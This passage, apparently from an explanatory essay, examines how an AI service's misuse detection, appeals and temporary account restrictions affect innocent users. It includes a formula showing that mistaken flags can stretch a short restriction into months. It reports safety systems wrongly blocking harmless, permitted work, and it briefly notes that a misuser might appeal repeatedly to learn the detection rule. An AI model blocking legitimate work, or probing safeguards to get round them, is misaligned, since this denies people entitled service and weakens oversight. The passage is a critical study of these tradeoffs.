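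A service can reduce this risk by showing the disputed messages only during an appeal, after a person has reviewed the case. Someone with many accounts could still appeal repeatedly to learn the rule, so the service might limit detailed explanations to users who have verified their identity. But then people who can't pass an identity check would also get less detailed explanations.

A notice about extra checks doesn't mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Users can report a mistake in several ways, but not all of them lead to a remedy. Support staff can look into repeated blocks of harmless work, but they can't overrule a failed identity verification or explain why it failed. Clicking the thumbs-down button helps OpenAI improve its systems but, under the June rules, didn't immediately lift account-level checks. Some of the complaints Vaughan collected describe mistaken flags that also blocked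 verification. Users in that position could have trouble both clearing the flag and getting around it.

### Making mistakes less costly

A service can start with a response that does little harm if the flag is wrong. In its API, OpenAI may first hold back a suspected user's answer until extra checks finish, instead of showing it as the model writes it. If the answer passes, an innocent user has lost only some time. Stronger responses, such as suspension, can wait until the evidence is better, but a misuser may get what they need before the service reaches them.

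Human review before a suspension protects innocent users only if reviewers have enough time and context, and false positives use up that time. OpenAI warned that false positives create a "needle-in-a-haystack" problem that can delay the discovery of malicious users. A stricter detector can therefore protect the public less if the review team doesn't grow with it.

Letting evidence expire also helps, but the details matter. The account-level checks OpenAI described in June were temporary, but new risky-looking activity could extend them. Suppose such a restriction ends after seven days without a flag. If an innocent user gets *λ* mistaken flags a day at random, the restriction lasts an average of

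(*e*^(7*λ*) − 1)/*λ* days.

The engineer in the example gets about five mistaken flags in 30 days and would wait 13 days on average. Someone with 20 mistaken flags in the same period would wait 158 days. A restriction that seems short can therefore become almost permanent for people whose daily work sets off the detector.

A fixed end date would prevent this, but it would also restore access to users who were still misusing the service. A better rule might extend a restriction only after a reviewer confirms the new flags. The reviewer might also notice that the same harmless work keeps causing the flags, and could then exempt it.
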